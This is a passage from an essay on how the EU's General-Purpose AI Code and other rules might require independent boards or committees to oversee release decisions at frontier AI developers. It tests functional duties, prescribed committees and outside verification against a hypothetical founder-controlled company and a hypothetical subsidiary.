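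### Two companies to test the wording

Suppose two developers each have a model almost ready for release. At both companies, the chief risk officer wants two more months to repair the safeguards, and the chief executive wants to launch on time.

The *founder's company* is listed, and its founder is chief executive and has 60% of the votes. The other eight directors are outsiders. The *subsidiary* trains its own models and sells them in the EU under its own name. A listed parent with scattered shareholders owns all its shares, and the subsidiary's three directors are executives of the parent who have no management job at the subsidiary.

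### Keeping the duty functional

The best argument for the Code's approach is that developers change form faster than anyone can rewrite a rule. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all changed structure or ownership in 2025 or 2026, and a duty to have someone oversee the executives needed no amendment. The Code also lets a company use the body that knows most, such as OpenAI's committee, and does not require an American board to break American law. Evidence from banks adds some support, because banks legally required to create risk committees did not become safer.

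In the founder's company, a committee of outside directors could fully meet the duty and ask for the delay, and the founder could still refuse and replace them. No definition of functions can solve this, because a functional duty governs what people do once appointed, and the founder's power comes from appointing them.

The subsidiary has a different problem. Its three directors qualify as overseers but work for the parent's chief executive. Better functional wording could fix this. EU banking guidelines already extend some governance rules to owners who take decisions themselves. If the Code likewise treated anyone who effectively decides on a release as part of the executive function, the parent's executives could not serve as overseers. The parent's outside directors would be the obvious replacements.

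### Prescribing a committee with conditions

Supporters of a prescribed committee can point out that regulators have written such conditions many times, and companies have operated under them. The SEC adapted its audit committee rule to German and Japanese boards, the FTC protected members of Facebook's privacy committee from removal, and two attorneys general barred the chair of OpenAI's committee from sitting on the company's board. A regulator can check these conditions from documents, without judging how well a committee understood a model.

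Regulation YY's conditions alone would do little in the founder's company. The founder could appoint a well-qualified independent chair and expert member and still replace them. Banks are less exposed to this problem because anyone acquiring control of one generally needs a regulator's clearance, whereas nobody vets the founder of an AI developer. A condition on removal is therefore essential, and it would also have to cover refusal to re-elect. If it required the consent of a majority of the votes the founder does not hold, he would need support from other shareholders with more than 20% of all votes.

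Even then, the committee could not delay the launch unless the rule gave it that power. The founder could also refuse to sign a voluntary code with such terms, as Meta refused to sign the existing, much milder one.

The same condition has no effect in the subsidiary, because the parent holds every vote and there are no other shareholders whose consent it could need. The rule would have to place the committee at the parent or, as Regulation YY does for foreign banks, let the group choose between two boards and require an outsider on the one it picks. A group that wanted little interference would pick the subsidiary, where the outsider's colleagues would all work for the parent. Requiring the committee to sit wherever the release decision is made would prevent this, but it would bring back the functional test.

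Finding independent experts would also be difficult, because AI has fewer qualified people than banking and many of them work for a developer, own shares in one or advise a competitor. *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs*, a 2024 research agenda, left open the question of how to design committees that can offer informed and independent challenge. A three-year gap like the one in Regulation YY seems a reasonable compromise, since former researchers could serve once it had passed.

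A council outside the company might avoid some of the problems with elections. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms, argued for independent oversight of AI in its open letter *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Meta agreed in advance to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, so a founder can evidently accept some outside decisions. But Meta treats the Oversight Board's advice on wider policy as non-binding, and delaying a major model costs much more than restoring a post.

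### Requiring disclosure or results instead

Some critics would not regulate board structure, because a regulator cares whether a model is safe, and a founder who listens may do better than a committee that meets every condition. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, argues that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules and that competing verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes.

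Fathom was welcoming the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill's obligations grow with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes the top tier, which covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their published framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The thresholds count affiliates, so a group could not avoid the top tier by splitting itself up. The approach's main attraction is that neither test company's board structure would affect the standard.

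In the founder's company, the verifier is harder to control than a director because the founder cannot remove it by a vote, though he can hire a more lenient one when the contract ends. The bill's emergency powers apply to imminent catastrophic risk, so a government would probably not intervene in a two-month dispute about safeguards. Fathom itself wants officials to have tools they can use earlier.

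Disclosure has some effect on the founder. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. If the framework promised a safety committee and the founder abolished it, he would probably have to explain himself in public. But he also approves the framework and can avoid this by never promising a committee, so disclosure rules tend to reward companies that promise little.

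For the subsidiary, publication would at least reveal that its overseers are all executives of the parent, which the parent's shareholders and the press could use. Liability for harm, which Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center calls for in NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), works less well for a subsidiary. A parent does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts, so a subsidiary with few assets could cause far more damage than it could pay for. A founder's company has its whole business at stake, though even that may be small next to the harm.

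Results also come too late to be the only test, because catastrophes are rare and a company can release several poorly checked models before one does serious damage. Disclosure and verification are better seen as ways to find out whether overseers are doing their job, and someone inside the company still has to receive the verifier's report and be able to act on it.

### The Code's review and the European standards

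The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the middle of 2027. Public proposals so far, such as Fan and Nguyen's for American corporate law, mostly concern new laws and outside checks. None seems to offer replacement wording for Measure 8.1. An advisory committee recommended in 2025 that the SEC require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to Crowell & Moring.

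A review could borrow from these approaches without changing the basic duty. Stricter terms fit most naturally in the presumption of fulfilment, because a company that dislikes them can still show compliance in another way. The drafters could, for example, reserve the presumption for companies where a controlling holder acting alone cannot remove the overseers, and require corporate groups to name a committee at the level where they decide on releases. A founder who refused would keep his powers but would have to explain to the AI Office why his arrangement works as well, which is a modest penalty but more than he faces now.

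A European standard could eventually replace the Code as the main way of showing compliance. The Commission's 2023 request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC covered high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not Article 55. They missed the original 2025 deadline for that work, so a standard for models with systemic risk may be some way off.

The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Standards for management systems usually assign such duties to "top management", which ISO, the international standards body, defines as whoever directs and controls an organisation at the highest level. That term would fit every company, but it could mean the chief executive as easily as the board. A standard for Article 55 that used it would lose the Code's division between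 the people who run a company and those who supervise them.
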